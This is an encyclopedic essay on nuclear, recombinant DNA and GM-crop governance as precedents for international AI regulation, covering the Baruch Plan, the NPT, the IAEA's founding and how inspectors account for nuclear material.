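# International governance precedents for AI: nuclear safeguards, recombinant DNA guidelines and genetically modified food rules

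## Three technologies, three kinds of international rule

International technology governance consists of the treaties, guidelines and laws that governments and professions use to try to limit the harm a technology can do across borders without losing its benefits. Three cases from the second half of the twentieth century serve as precedents in the debate over how to govern artificial intelligence (AI): nuclear energy, recombinant DNA research (work with DNA that scientists have joined together from different organisms) and genetically modified crops. Governments dealt with nuclear energy through a treaty and international inspectors. For recombinant DNA, biologists drafted safety rules for their own laboratories, and the public bodies that funded the research applied them. For genetically modified crops, countries passed their own laws, which differed so much that they led to trade disputes.

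### Dual use

A dual-use technology has peaceful and harmful uses that rely on largely the same knowledge, materials or equipment. Uranium enrichment is the textbook case. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent, and a bomb designer wants around 90 per cent. The same centrifuges can produce both by spinning uranium gas to separate the lighter isotope a little at a time. An operator who can make reactor fuel can therefore make bomb material by running the gas through more rounds.

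A laboratory bacterium with a foreign gene is also dual-use. Much the same cutting and joining of DNA can make *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, produce human insulin for diabetics or a toxin. But in the 1970s biologists worried more about accidents than deliberate misuse. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria, and put the result into *E. coli*. Colleagues persuaded him to stop before the last step. They feared that the tumour virus's DNA might get out of the laboratory and infect people, because other strains of *E. coli* live in the human intestine.

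Herbicide-tolerant crops fit the definition badly. They let a farmer spray a field with weedkiller without harming the crop, a trait with no known use as a weapon. People argued instead over whether the food was safe, whether the genes would spread to wild plants, whether to trust the companies that sold the seed, and whether a country could refuse imports of the crop. The case matters because it shows what happens when governments reach opposite decisions about the same product.

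Governments, lawyers and engineers had to negotiate the line between peaceful and dangerous uses of nuclear technology. Röhrlich, a historian of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that most proliferation crises have centered on disagreements about where that line is. She therefore rejects the idea that nuclear technology has a hard line and AI lacks one.

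### The three regimes

US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency to the UN General Assembly in December 1953, and states founded the IAEA in 1957. The agency, based in Vienna, promotes civilian nuclear technology. It also runs safeguards, which are the accounting, monitoring and inspection it uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which states began to sign in 1968 and which took effect in 1970, made safeguards compulsory for members without nuclear weapons, as part of a bargain that also promised them access to civilian technology. States can belong to the agency without joining the treaty. The IAEA had 176 member states in 2023, TRT World reported, including Israel, which has never joined the NPT.

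Researchers made the first move to restrict recombinant DNA work. In 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists worldwide for a moratorium on certain experiments, meaning a temporary halt while people worked out rules for them. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and agreed that experiments with a higher estimated risk should have stricter containment. Containment means using physical barriers or weakened organisms to keep an experiment's products from escaping the laboratory. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of biomedical research, turned the scheme into the NIH Guidelines and made compliance a condition of its grants.

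Rules for genetically modified crops have no single founding moment. In 1986 the White House issued its Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided the new products among existing agencies under existing statutes. The framework was based on product-based regulation, in which the properties of the finished product trigger the rules. In 1990 the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, adopted process-based regulation in a directive on the deliberate release of genetically modified organisms. Under the directive, using the technique was enough to trigger a duty to seek approval, whatever the resulting plant was like. U.S. officials could therefore treat a soybean as a fairly ordinary crop while European officials treated the same soybean as a special case.

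### Treaty, soft law and national law

The NPT is a treaty, the NIH Guidelines began as soft law, and the rules on genetically modified crops are national law or close to it. A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and the NPT has a clause that allows them to withdraw.

Soft law consists of guidelines and standards that are not legally binding in themselves. No legislature passed the NIH Guidelines, but a university that ignored them put its grants at risk, which gave them much more force than their legal status would suggest. They had this force only over recipients of NIH funding, so a company spending its own money could ignore them.

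Courts and penalties enforce national law, but only within a country's borders. The European directive does not fit this category neatly, because a group of states adopted it jointly and each then had to write its content into domestic law. The difference hardly matters to a farmer in Iowa, because in both cases a foreign government decides whether the harvest may enter.

The three kinds of rule can also work in layers, and they have begun to do so for AI. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes a division of labour that was taking shape in late 2026, in which the UN offers a place to coordinate, standards bodies turn shared principles into technical requirements, and national governments write and enforce the obligations. It is still unsettled who has the power to enforce which rules.

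### Four tests of a global rule

Whether an international rule works depends on which of four questions is asked: who joins, who complies, whether outcomes differ from what would have happened without the rule, and whether the rule survives when new facts emerge.

Almost every state has joined the NPT, but India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it. They make up a third of the world's nine nuclear-armed countries, counting Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal. The Turkish news report *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, İran'da NPT'den çekilme çağrılarını akıllıca bulmadı* covers a November 2026 press conference where Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, responded to critics who accused him of treating Iran and Israel by different standards. He said the two have different legal duties because only Iran is in the treaty. On compliance, he confirmed that his inspectors were working at only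 one site in Iran, the Bushehr power station.

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, defines a governance failure as an outcome that people broadly consider adverse and that "results from a breach of the existing controls". An Iranian bomb built in secret from inspectors would count. Israel's arsenal would not, because Israel has breached no treaty promise. The definition therefore covers countries that break a treaty's rules but not countries that never join. For a technology in which a handful of countries lead, failure to join may be the bigger worry.

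Outcomes are the hardest of the four to judge. President Kennedy feared that by the 1970s "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have nuclear weapons. By Vermeer's count, only ten states have acquired them, though dozens could have, and one of the ten, South Africa, dismantled its arsenal. Vermeer lists this among the unequivocal successes of nuclear governance. The numbers are weaker evidence for the treaty than they look, because Kennedy's figure was a guess about the future and nobody has observed a world without the NPT. Other things also held the number down, including the cost of a weapons programme and American promises to defend allies such as Japan and West Germany. Vermeer himself notes that Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology, probably sped up proliferation, though it also produced important parts of the system that now restrains it.

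Another test of a rule is whether the people who oversee it can loosen or tighten it in response to new facts without starting again from nothing. Rules for a new technology rest on guesses about its dangers, and those guesses can be too high or too low. By 1978 a group of experts had concluded that recombinant DNA posed almost no practical hazard to the general public, and the strict early guidelines began to look excessive. The nuclear inspectorate had the opposite experience after the 1991 Gulf War, when it emerged that inspectors had missed a secret Iraqi weapons programme.

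### Models, weights and compute

The AI systems at issue are trained models, which consist largely of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model does well at tasks such as predicting the next word of a text. After training, anyone with access to the file of weights can copy it. Biometric Update points out that nobody can recall the weights if they leave the developer's control.

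Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run a model. They count it in arithmetic operations (FLOP). A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability available at the time, so a frontier model of 2023 is an ordinary one in 2026. Training one takes a great deal of compute, which requires specialised chips, large buildings and a lot of electricity.

This matters for the nuclear comparison because, as Vermeer argues, effective governance has mostly focused on physical things. Uranium and chips are physical, while model weights are much closer to knowledge. People who want an inspectorate for AI therefore look for a chokepoint, a scarce input or step that a regulator can watch or block because few actors supply it. They usually propose chips.

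### How the comparison entered the AI debate

On 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a US Senate subcommittee, according to *Transcript*, a rush record of the hearing published by the journalist Justin Hendrix (2023). Altman suggested that the United States might license and test AI models above a threshold of capability. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, went further and proposed an international agency, partly because companies would not want to train a separate model for each of 190 countries. Exporters of genetically modified crops had already faced a similar problem with differing national rules. Senator Dick Durbin asked how such an agency would get its authority. Marcus thought the question was not one for him to answer. Altman admitted that the idea sounded naive, but said, "We've done it before with the IAEA."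 He thought it was workable because of the chip supply chain and the power the United States has over the companies in it.

Six days later, OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman and two co-founders. They expected the world to need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, by which they meant future AI systems far more capable than human experts. Any project above a threshold of capability or compute would come under an international authority with the power to inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict deployment. Companies could adopt parts of this voluntarily at first, and individual countries could follow. Models well below the threshold would not need licences or audits, and each country would decide for itself on issues such as what an AI may say. They also cited synthetic biology, alongside nuclear energy,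 as an earlier technology whose risks required more than a reactive policy.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, took up the idea on 12 June. In his prepared text, *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity* (2023), he repeated developers' warning that AI was a threat to humanity on a par with nuclear war. He also told reporters that he would favour an AI agency modelled on the IAEA. According to Jamaica Observer's *UN chief calls for coordinated global action on disinformation* (2023), he liked the IAEA because it was knowledge-based and had some regulatory powers. He added, according to TRT World, that only member states could create such an agency.

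In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful models for six months. Vermeer compares such appeals with the earlier calls to suspend genetic engineering experiments.

Support for a strong regulator has wavered since. Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025 and warned that ill-considered regulation could slow American AI down, according to Fortune (2025). In September 2026 he and Dario Amodei, the head of the rival company Anthropic, asked the UN Security Council for international safeguards. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that at that meeting the French foreign minister compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age, while the White House science adviser rejected any new global governance structure. So far the UN itself has set up a scientific panel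 of 40 members, which does not carry out inspections. Guterres presented it in the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026) as a body to assess the effects of AI.

Critics of the nuclear analogy cite the same history. Durbin set aside the nuclear example at the hearing because government had been involved in that technology "from day one", whereas private companies build AI. Röhrlich lists this among the popular counterarguments, along with the objection that AI has had no Hiroshima to prove its danger. Quartz responded to OpenAI's proposal by pointing to the IAEA's own troubles. North Korea left the agency in 1994, and its director general said in 2019 that tight budgets made it hard to keep up with inspections. Even Grossi expressed doubts in a July 2026 interview with the Russian state news agency, РИА Новости's *Гросси выступил против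 глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026), asking how anyone could lump together what happens in Russia, China and the United States and claim to govern it. He recommended common criteria and direct work with the leading AI companies, modelled on the IAEA's dealings with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation.

Vermeer argues that the right precedent depends on how AI develops. If dangerous systems stay expensive and tied to hardware that inspectors can monitor, something like the nuclear model may suit them. If AI becomes both dangerous and widely accessible, the way genetic engineering was handled is a closer precedent. That seems right, but a good fit between a technology and a set of rules has never been enough to get the rules adopted. States took more than a decade after the Second World War to create the first international nuclear authority. Röhrlich writes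 that they adopted the instruments they were willing to agree on, not the most foolproof ones available.

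## How states came to accept a nuclear agency

The American officials who first planned the control of nuclear energy believed that an agency of inspectors would fail. In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee gave the technical work to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, the head of a public power authority in Tennessee. The group's physicist was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. He taught the others the subject and then led the drafting of its report (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*).

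### Ownership instead of inspection

Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, began with the dual-use problem. If each country ran its own plants and promised not to make bombs, inspectors would have to work out what the operators intended. The consultants cited an estimate that guarding one diffusion plant, the type then used to enrich uranium on a large scale, would take 300 inspectors. The inspectors would have to check staff as well as meters and accounts, and track where scientists and probably students were working. They would also need to know as much as the operators, because they could not search for a kind of factory they had never heard of. The consultants doubted that good people would take the job, which offered "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and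 dreary task". They also expected countries that suspected their neighbours of cheating to start secret programmes themselves.

They proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could produce bomb material, while countries would keep safer activities, such as research and power generation, under licence. This would make the inspector's job much easier. Inspectors cannot infer a government's intentions just from its possession of an enrichment plant, but under this scheme possession alone would be a clear violation, as the Carnegie Endowment (2005) points out. The consultants thought the scheme was manageable because uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. They also wanted the Authority to spread its plants among many countries, so that if the system collapsed and governments seized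 the plants on their soil, no country would be far ahead.

One technical weakness of the plan was its reliance on "denaturing" reactor fuel. The consultants hoped that mixing in another isotope would make the fuel unusable in a bomb but still able to produce power. They admitted that a skilled country could remove the added isotope. Other scientists attacked the idea as soon as the plan became public, and Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that it was misguided. Without denaturing, a country might be able to make bombs with fuel from its own power reactors.

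### Baruch's version and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. Baruch kept the Authority but left more of the mining and refining to private industry. His main addition was a set of penalties, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. In the speech, which appears in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he asked states to agree in advance on the penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. He argued that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the consultants had relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

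The order of the steps favoured the United States, which would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working. The Authority would begin by surveying the world's uranium, including Soviet deposits that American officials knew little about. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have learned a great deal and then withdrawn. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made the same complaint at the time. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its uranium and the state of its research, and that the Americans wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue.

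Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would ban atomic weapons first and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. The United States would have given up its arsenal with little assurance that nobody else was building one. The Soviet position later moved a little. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes documents from Stalin's files showing that he agreed in November to call for permanent international inspection bodies within the Security Council system.

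At the end of December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report that contained Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it, so the plan had effectively failed. The talks were suspended in November 1949, a few months after the first Soviet nuclear test, according to *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress (Wu, 1972).

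### Why the plan failed

Stalin may never have intended to accept any plan. He had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Gromyko wrote four decades later that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb and understood that Truman would not give up his. The archive documents support this reading but don't prove it. They show Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, editing resolutions closely, which a government might do either to reach an agreement or to look reasonable while it built a bomb.

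The dispute over whether disarmament or inspection should come first would have troubled even a more willing leader. The United States had bombs and the Soviet Union had none, so either first step would have left one side exposed. Inspectors with enough access to reassure the United States would also have learned where Soviet nuclear sites were, and the United States could have used that information to bomb them in a preventive attack.

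Baruch considered the veto the central issue. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called his veto clause "unrealistic". Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all thought the question hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to act anyway and the only serious sanction left would be war. They were probably right about the strategy, but Baruch had told the American public so often that ending the veto was essential that he had little political room to give way. OSTI, an information office of the US Department of Energy, still lists the Soviet refusal to surrender the veto among the reasons for the abstention.

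American domestic politics made matters worse. Truman picked Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him, and Baruch then rewrote the plan partly because he refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas. Many of the scientists who favoured international control spent 1946 on a separate dispute over whether civilians or soldiers should run the American programme. Officials also overestimated the country's nuclear advantage. One war plan of January 1946 assumed an arsenal of 196 bombs when the United States had about seven, and most policymakers expected the monopoly to last for years.

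Zaidi and Dafoe judge the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several of these causes might each have been enough. They think better-informed negotiators would not have saved the plan. They also note that, with only one case, nobody can test what would have happened without a particular cause.

Zaidi and Dafoe find it more remarkable that a government with a monopoly on the bomb made such a plan its official policy. The Second World War had just discredited ordinary diplomacy, and Hiroshima had shown people what the next war might look like. Governments were already setting up new bodies such as the UN, and physicists had enormous prestige. This opportunity lasted less than a year. News of a Soviet spy ring and Churchill's "Iron Curtain" speech came in February and March 1946, and by the middle of the year, Zaidi and Dafoe write, the US administration was negotiating only for propaganda.

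### Assistance in return for inspection

When Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace at the UN in December 1953, the Soviet Union and Britain also had bombs. He asked for much less than Baruch had. Governments with nuclear material would contribute some of it to an international agency, which would store it and distribute it for use in medicine, farming and electricity generation. He stressed that states could begin without first agreeing on a worldwide inspection system. According to Röhrlich, Eisenhower also wanted to make nuclear development respectable despite its risks, draw public attention away from weapons, and shape the new world order.

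The Soviet government first repeated its demand for a ban on nuclear weapons, then dropped it as a precondition in 1954 and joined the negotiations. In October 1956 a conference of 81 states approved the Statute of the IAEA, which took effect in July 1957.

Under the Statute, a state that receives material, equipment or expertise through the agency promises in return not to use it for any military purpose and lets inspectors check. States kept their own mines and plants, although the 1946 consultants had thought this would make control fail, and the world came to rely on the kind of inspection they had thought inadequate. At first, a country that took no help from the agency was inspected only if it asked to be or a supplier required it. Homi Bhabha, the physicist who led India's nuclear programme, objected that this burdened poor countries that needed help and exempted those that already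 had uranium and bombs.

Eisenhower's bank of nuclear material was little used because the United States and other suppliers preferred to deal directly with their customers. They later asked the agency to take over the inspections that came with many of these deals.

Law and Ho (2023), in *Can a dual mandate be a model*, ask what AI governance can learn from the IAEA's double task of promotion and control. Combining the two is attractive mainly because it gives states a reason to join. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, found the same inducement in the body that polices the chemical weapons ban, which helps its members with peaceful chemistry. The 1946 consultants had favoured a double role for other reasons. They thought an agency with constructive work to do would attract better staff and keep up with the science. But an agency whose job is to promote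 an industry has a motive to overlook its faults. Because of this concern, the United States split up its own Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 and gave safety to a separate regulator, while the IAEA kept both jobs.

A Board of Governors runs the agency between yearly meetings of the General Conference, in which every member state sits. According to Wasil and colleagues, 13 of the Board's 35 seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the Conference elects the other 22 members for two years, taking regional balance into account. This gives the leading nuclear countries a near-permanent place without giving them a majority. The Board chooses the director general by a two-thirds majority, subject to the Conference's approval. The agency itself cannot impose trade sanctions or use force. When inspectors find a serious breach, the Board can report the state to the UN Security Council,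 where the veto that Baruch wanted to abolish still applies.

### The exchange of 1968

The Statute did not prohibit a member from building a bomb with its own materials. France tested one in 1960 and China in 1964. By then the United States and the Soviet Union were equally worried about which country might be next, and they worked out a common draft of the NPT and took it to other governments.

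The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. These five promise not to hand over nuclear weapons or help others to acquire them. All other members promise never to make or acquire them, and to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful programmes, whether they imported it or produced it themselves. In return, they get a right to peaceful nuclear technology, a promise of cooperation from members able to provide it, and every member's promise to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. Any member may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

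This exchange was unequal. Countries without the bomb had to keep their promise immediately and let inspectors check it, while the promise to disarm had no deadline and no inspections. World stockpiles kept growing for sixteen years after the treaty took effect, to about 70,000 warheads in 1986 by the Federation of American Scientists' estimate, before falling to roughly 12,000. The five weapon states also did not have to admit inspectors to their civilian plants. Industrial countries without bombs complained that this put their own companies at a disadvantage, and in 1967 President Johnson offered to open most American civilian facilities to inspectors.

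The Non-Proliferation Treaty was to run for 25 years, after which its members would decide whether to extend it. The states without nuclear weapons could threaten to let it lapse, which was their one source of collective leverage. They gave this up in 1995, when they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely in exchange for new political commitments on disarmament.

Some governments refused the exchange. France and China did not join the treaty until 1992, even though it recognised both as weapon states. India, one of three countries that never signed, has long argued that the treaty permanently divides the world into those allowed to have nuclear weapons and everyone else. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 studies, notes that critics object similarly to any scheme that depends on a "club" of technologically advanced states.

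Hatz also summarises an explanation by Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) of why the NPT succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed. The Soviet Union saw Baruch's proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance. By the 1960s each superpower could destroy the other, and both had an interest in keeping the number of nuclear countries small. This explains the cooperation between Washington and Moscow well, but is less helpful in explaining why dozens of weaker states signed. Many of them had no realistic prospect of a bomb and mainly wanted assurance that their neighbours would not build one. The NPT was also much easier for the superpowers to accept, since Baruch's plan would eventually have required the Americans to give up their arsenal and the Soviets their programme, while the NPT let both keep their weapons.

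### Did sharing technology buy restraint?

India's first bomb shows how the exchange could go wrong. In the mid-1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States provided heavy water for it. India promised to use them for peaceful purposes, but the deal predated the IAEA and did not provide for its inspectors. In 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from that reactor and called the test peaceful.

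In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced a military threat. Even apparently harmless help, such as training scientists, raised the risk. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow reported a similar link for IAEA help with producing and processing nuclear fuel.

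These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that sharing technology was enough to secure good behaviour. They are not conclusive, though, because a government already considering a bomb has more reason to ask for civilian help, and statistical controls can only partly correct for that. Most recipients of such help never built a weapon. Nicholas Miller, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), found that countries with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire the bomb. He argued that such programmes make a country more capable of building one, but also attract outside scrutiny and leave it dependent on foreign suppliers, who can cut it off.

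In *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace* (2003), Peter Lavoy judged the results of Eisenhower's programme to be mixed, much as Vermeer did. The evidence suggests that the type of technology and the conditions attached to it mattered a great deal. An inspected power reactor that runs on imported fuel gives its owner much less of what a bomb requires than a plutonium-separation plant does. Supplier governments drew this conclusion after India's test and formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts exports of enrichment and plutonium-separation equipment. Many developing countries complained that the suppliers were taking back part of what the NPT had promised them.

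## How inspectors count nuclear material

Export controls can keep a plutonium plant out of a country, but many countries already hold nuclear material. IAEA inspectors check where it is, much as auditors check a company. The government declares what it has, inspectors compare the declaration with the operators' records and with the material itself, and once a year the agency reports a conclusion about each country. According to its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022), the agency aims for "credible assurances" rather than certainty, and relies on the risk of early detection to deter governments from cheating.

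### Declarations and samples

A government that joins the NPT without nuclear weapons signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement and sends the agency a list of its nuclear material. It also fills in a questionnaire about each plant's design, covering the layout, the amounts of material, the material's route through the building and how the operator measures it. Inspectors compare the finished building with this description and return to check it for as long as the plant exists, because an undeclared pipe could let someone draw off material before it reaches the instruments.

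The agency then divides the plant into accounting zones, called material balance areas. The operator must be able to measure whatever enters a zone, leaves it or stays in it, and keeps a ledger of the amounts. The government reports changes to the agency in Vienna within 30 days of the end of each month. Usually once a year, the operator takes stock of everything in the zone and inspectors verify the result.

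Stocktaking is fairly simple at most power reactors, where the fuel comes in numbered assemblies that inspectors can count. It is much harder at bulk-handling plants, which enrich uranium, make fuel, or separate plutonium from spent fuel (reprocessing). Operators there have to weigh and analyse powders, liquids and gases.

Inspectors seldom measure every container. The IAEA's glossary gives a formula for the number they need to check:

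n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of containers in a group, D is the number a thief would have to empty to collect enough for a bomb, and β is the risk the agency will accept of missing the theft. Suppose a store has 200 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each. A government that wanted 8 kg would have to empty four. Inspectors who want a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of the four must check 88 cans. They need to check 32 for a 50 per cent chance and 11 for a 20 per cent chance, and the agency uses all three levels.

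The government might instead take 40 grams from every can. Each can would then be only 2 per cent short, and a quick radiation reading might not show the loss. Inspectors therefore check many items with portable detectors and send samples from a few to a laboratory.

### How much material, and how soon

In these calculations, "enough for a bomb" means a significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material at which the agency cannot rule out the possibility of making one bomb. This amount allows for losses during manufacture, so it differs from the critical mass, the smallest amount that will sustain a chain reaction. The glossary also gives estimates of how long a country would need to turn each material into metal parts for a weapon.

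| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal parts for a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from other forms |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from other forms |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg, as above | 1–3 months |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 (10 tonnes of natural uranium) | 3–12 months |

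The uranium figures count only the uranium-235. Uranium enriched to 90 per cent contains 25 kg of it in about 28 kg of material, while uranium enriched to 20 per cent contains that amount in 125 kg. The plutonium figure is disputed. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg, and critics have long argued that a skilled designer could use less.

These conversion times assume that a government has already prepared everything else, including the factory and the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. They are meant to guide how often inspectors visit. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes an earlier edition of the glossary, according to which detection time should roughly match conversion time. The agency's traditional goals were to detect a diversion within a month for separated plutonium and unirradiated highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in irradiated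 fuel, and a year for less enriched uranium. The one-month goal, which the critical study *Unsafeguardable* also cites, is longer than the ten days in which a country could convert metal into bomb parts, so inspectors could meet the goal and still detect the diversion after the parts were ready.

### The material balance

At the end of each accounting period, the operator works out how much material is missing on paper:

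material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

An imaginary reprocessing plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg in spent fuel, ships out 7,900 kg and ends with 560 kg. That leaves 40 kg unaccounted for, or five significant quantities. At a reactor, any figure other than zero would call for an investigation. The figure at a bulk-handling plant is almost never zero, because some plutonium sticks to pipes or goes out with the waste, and every measurement has some error.

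The glossary gives an expected uncertainty for closing the material balance of 1 per cent at a plutonium reprocessing plant and 0.2 per cent at a uranium enrichment plant. For a reprocessing plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, 1 per cent is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The 80 kg is a standard deviation, the amount by which the result would typically differ from zero if nobody had taken anything, so a shortfall of 40 kg is unremarkable.

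Statisticians usually set the alarm threshold at two or three standard deviations, here 160 or 240 kg, because a lower one would produce too many false accusations. If somebody stole 8 kg, the chance of a measured shortfall above 160 kg would rise only from about 2.3 to 2.9 per cent. A theft would have to be about 263 kg, enough for more than 30 bombs, for inspectors to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting it with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm.

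More frequent balances help, up to a point. One month's throughput is about 667 kg, and 1 per cent of that is less than 7 kg, below a significant quantity. But a thief could take a little each month, so the uncertainty over the whole year still matters. If the monthly errors were independent, they would partly cancel, leaving an uncertainty of about 23 kg for the year. If the same badly calibrated instrument caused them all, they would add up to 80 kg again. Operators also cannot empty a working plant every month, so they have to estimate how much material is inside the equipment.

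A government can hide a theft within this uncertainty by recording the loss accurately and letting it appear as unaccounted-for material. Or it can leave the books unchanged, so that they balance but some containers hold less than labelled. Inspectors can detect this second method only by measuring the containers. They also check waste figures, since an operator can hide a shortfall by overstating how much plutonium went into waste.

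### Seals, cameras and cotton cloths

Accounting alone cannot establish whether material is missing from a large plant, so the agency also monitors the material. Inspectors can seal a container after measuring it. Some seals are tags with unique markings, while others contain electronics that record every opening. Cameras cover storage pools and doorways, and radiation detectors register fuel as it passes. Many of these devices work unattended and, with the government's consent, can send encrypted data to the agency's headquarters in Vienna.

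Together these measures give what inspectors call continuity of knowledge. If a seal is intact and the camera shows no movement, they can rely on the earlier measurement. If a seal is broken, they have to measure again, even though a worker may have damaged it by accident and nothing may have been stolen. Measuring again requires access, which has been the problem with Iran's enriched uranium since the attacks of June 2025. The IAEA (2025) said in November that the status of those stocks urgently needed attention.

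Two plants might lend each other material so that inspectors count it twice. Inspectors can prevent this by visiting both plants at the same time. At fuel factories, they also make cheating harder by arriving at short notice on random dates. The operator sends daily records to a secure electronic mailbox without knowing when the next inspection will be, and inspectors compare those records with what they find.

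Environmental sampling can reveal unrecorded activities. An inspector wipes a surface with an ultraclean cotton cloth, helped by an assistant who avoids touching the cloth so as not to contaminate the sample. Beforehand, the team wipes its hands and clothes to check for contamination. A laboratory can then measure the isotopes in single particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. If a plant's owners say they enrich uranium only to 4 per cent and the cloth picks up particles at 60 per cent, they need to explain the difference, although the particles may have arrived on imported equipment.

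The agreements limit how much inspectors can do. A government can reject an individual inspector. Under the 1971 rules, inspectors on routine inspections can visit only agreed points in a plant. They must normally give 24 hours' notice where there is plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week's notice elsewhere. The rules also cap inspectors' working time at 50 person-days a year for a power reactor. For a large plutonium plant, the yearly cap in person-days is 30 times the square root of the largest of its stock, yearly throughput and potential yearly production, in kilograms. For the imaginary plant with a throughput of 8,000 kg, this gives about 2,680 person-days, or seven inspectors on site every day.

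### Miller's objection

In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology brought the statistical problem to a wider audience in *Are IAEA Safeguards on Bulk-Handling Facilities Effective?*, a paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington group that opposed the civilian use of plutonium. Miller argued that measurement errors at large plants were too large for accounting to reliably detect the loss of a bomb's worth of plutonium. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, a later critique, calls Miller's paper seminal and says it identified political as well as technical obstacles.

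The agency was already working on the problem through LASCAR, a forum held from 1988 to 1992 with Japan, the United States and European countries that had experience of reprocessing. The forum concluded that available techniques could safeguard large plants effectively, as long as inspectors combined frequent accounting with surveillance, unattended instruments and a close knowledge of the plant's design. J. E. Lovett was similarly optimistic in "International Safeguards for Reprocessing Can be Effective", part of a July 1990 symposium on bomb materials published by the American Physical Society (APS, 1990).

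Miller had shown what accounting alone could not do, and the agency answered a somewhat different question by replying that it did not depend on accounting alone. The IAEA still concedes his statistical point, saying in its glossary that detection through the material balance is unlikely where uncertainty is large. Nobody can calculate as precisely how likely a combination of cameras, seals and visits is to catch a theft. The IAEA Bulletin (1990) also warned that automation, though it protects workers from radiation, might make material harder for inspectors to reach.

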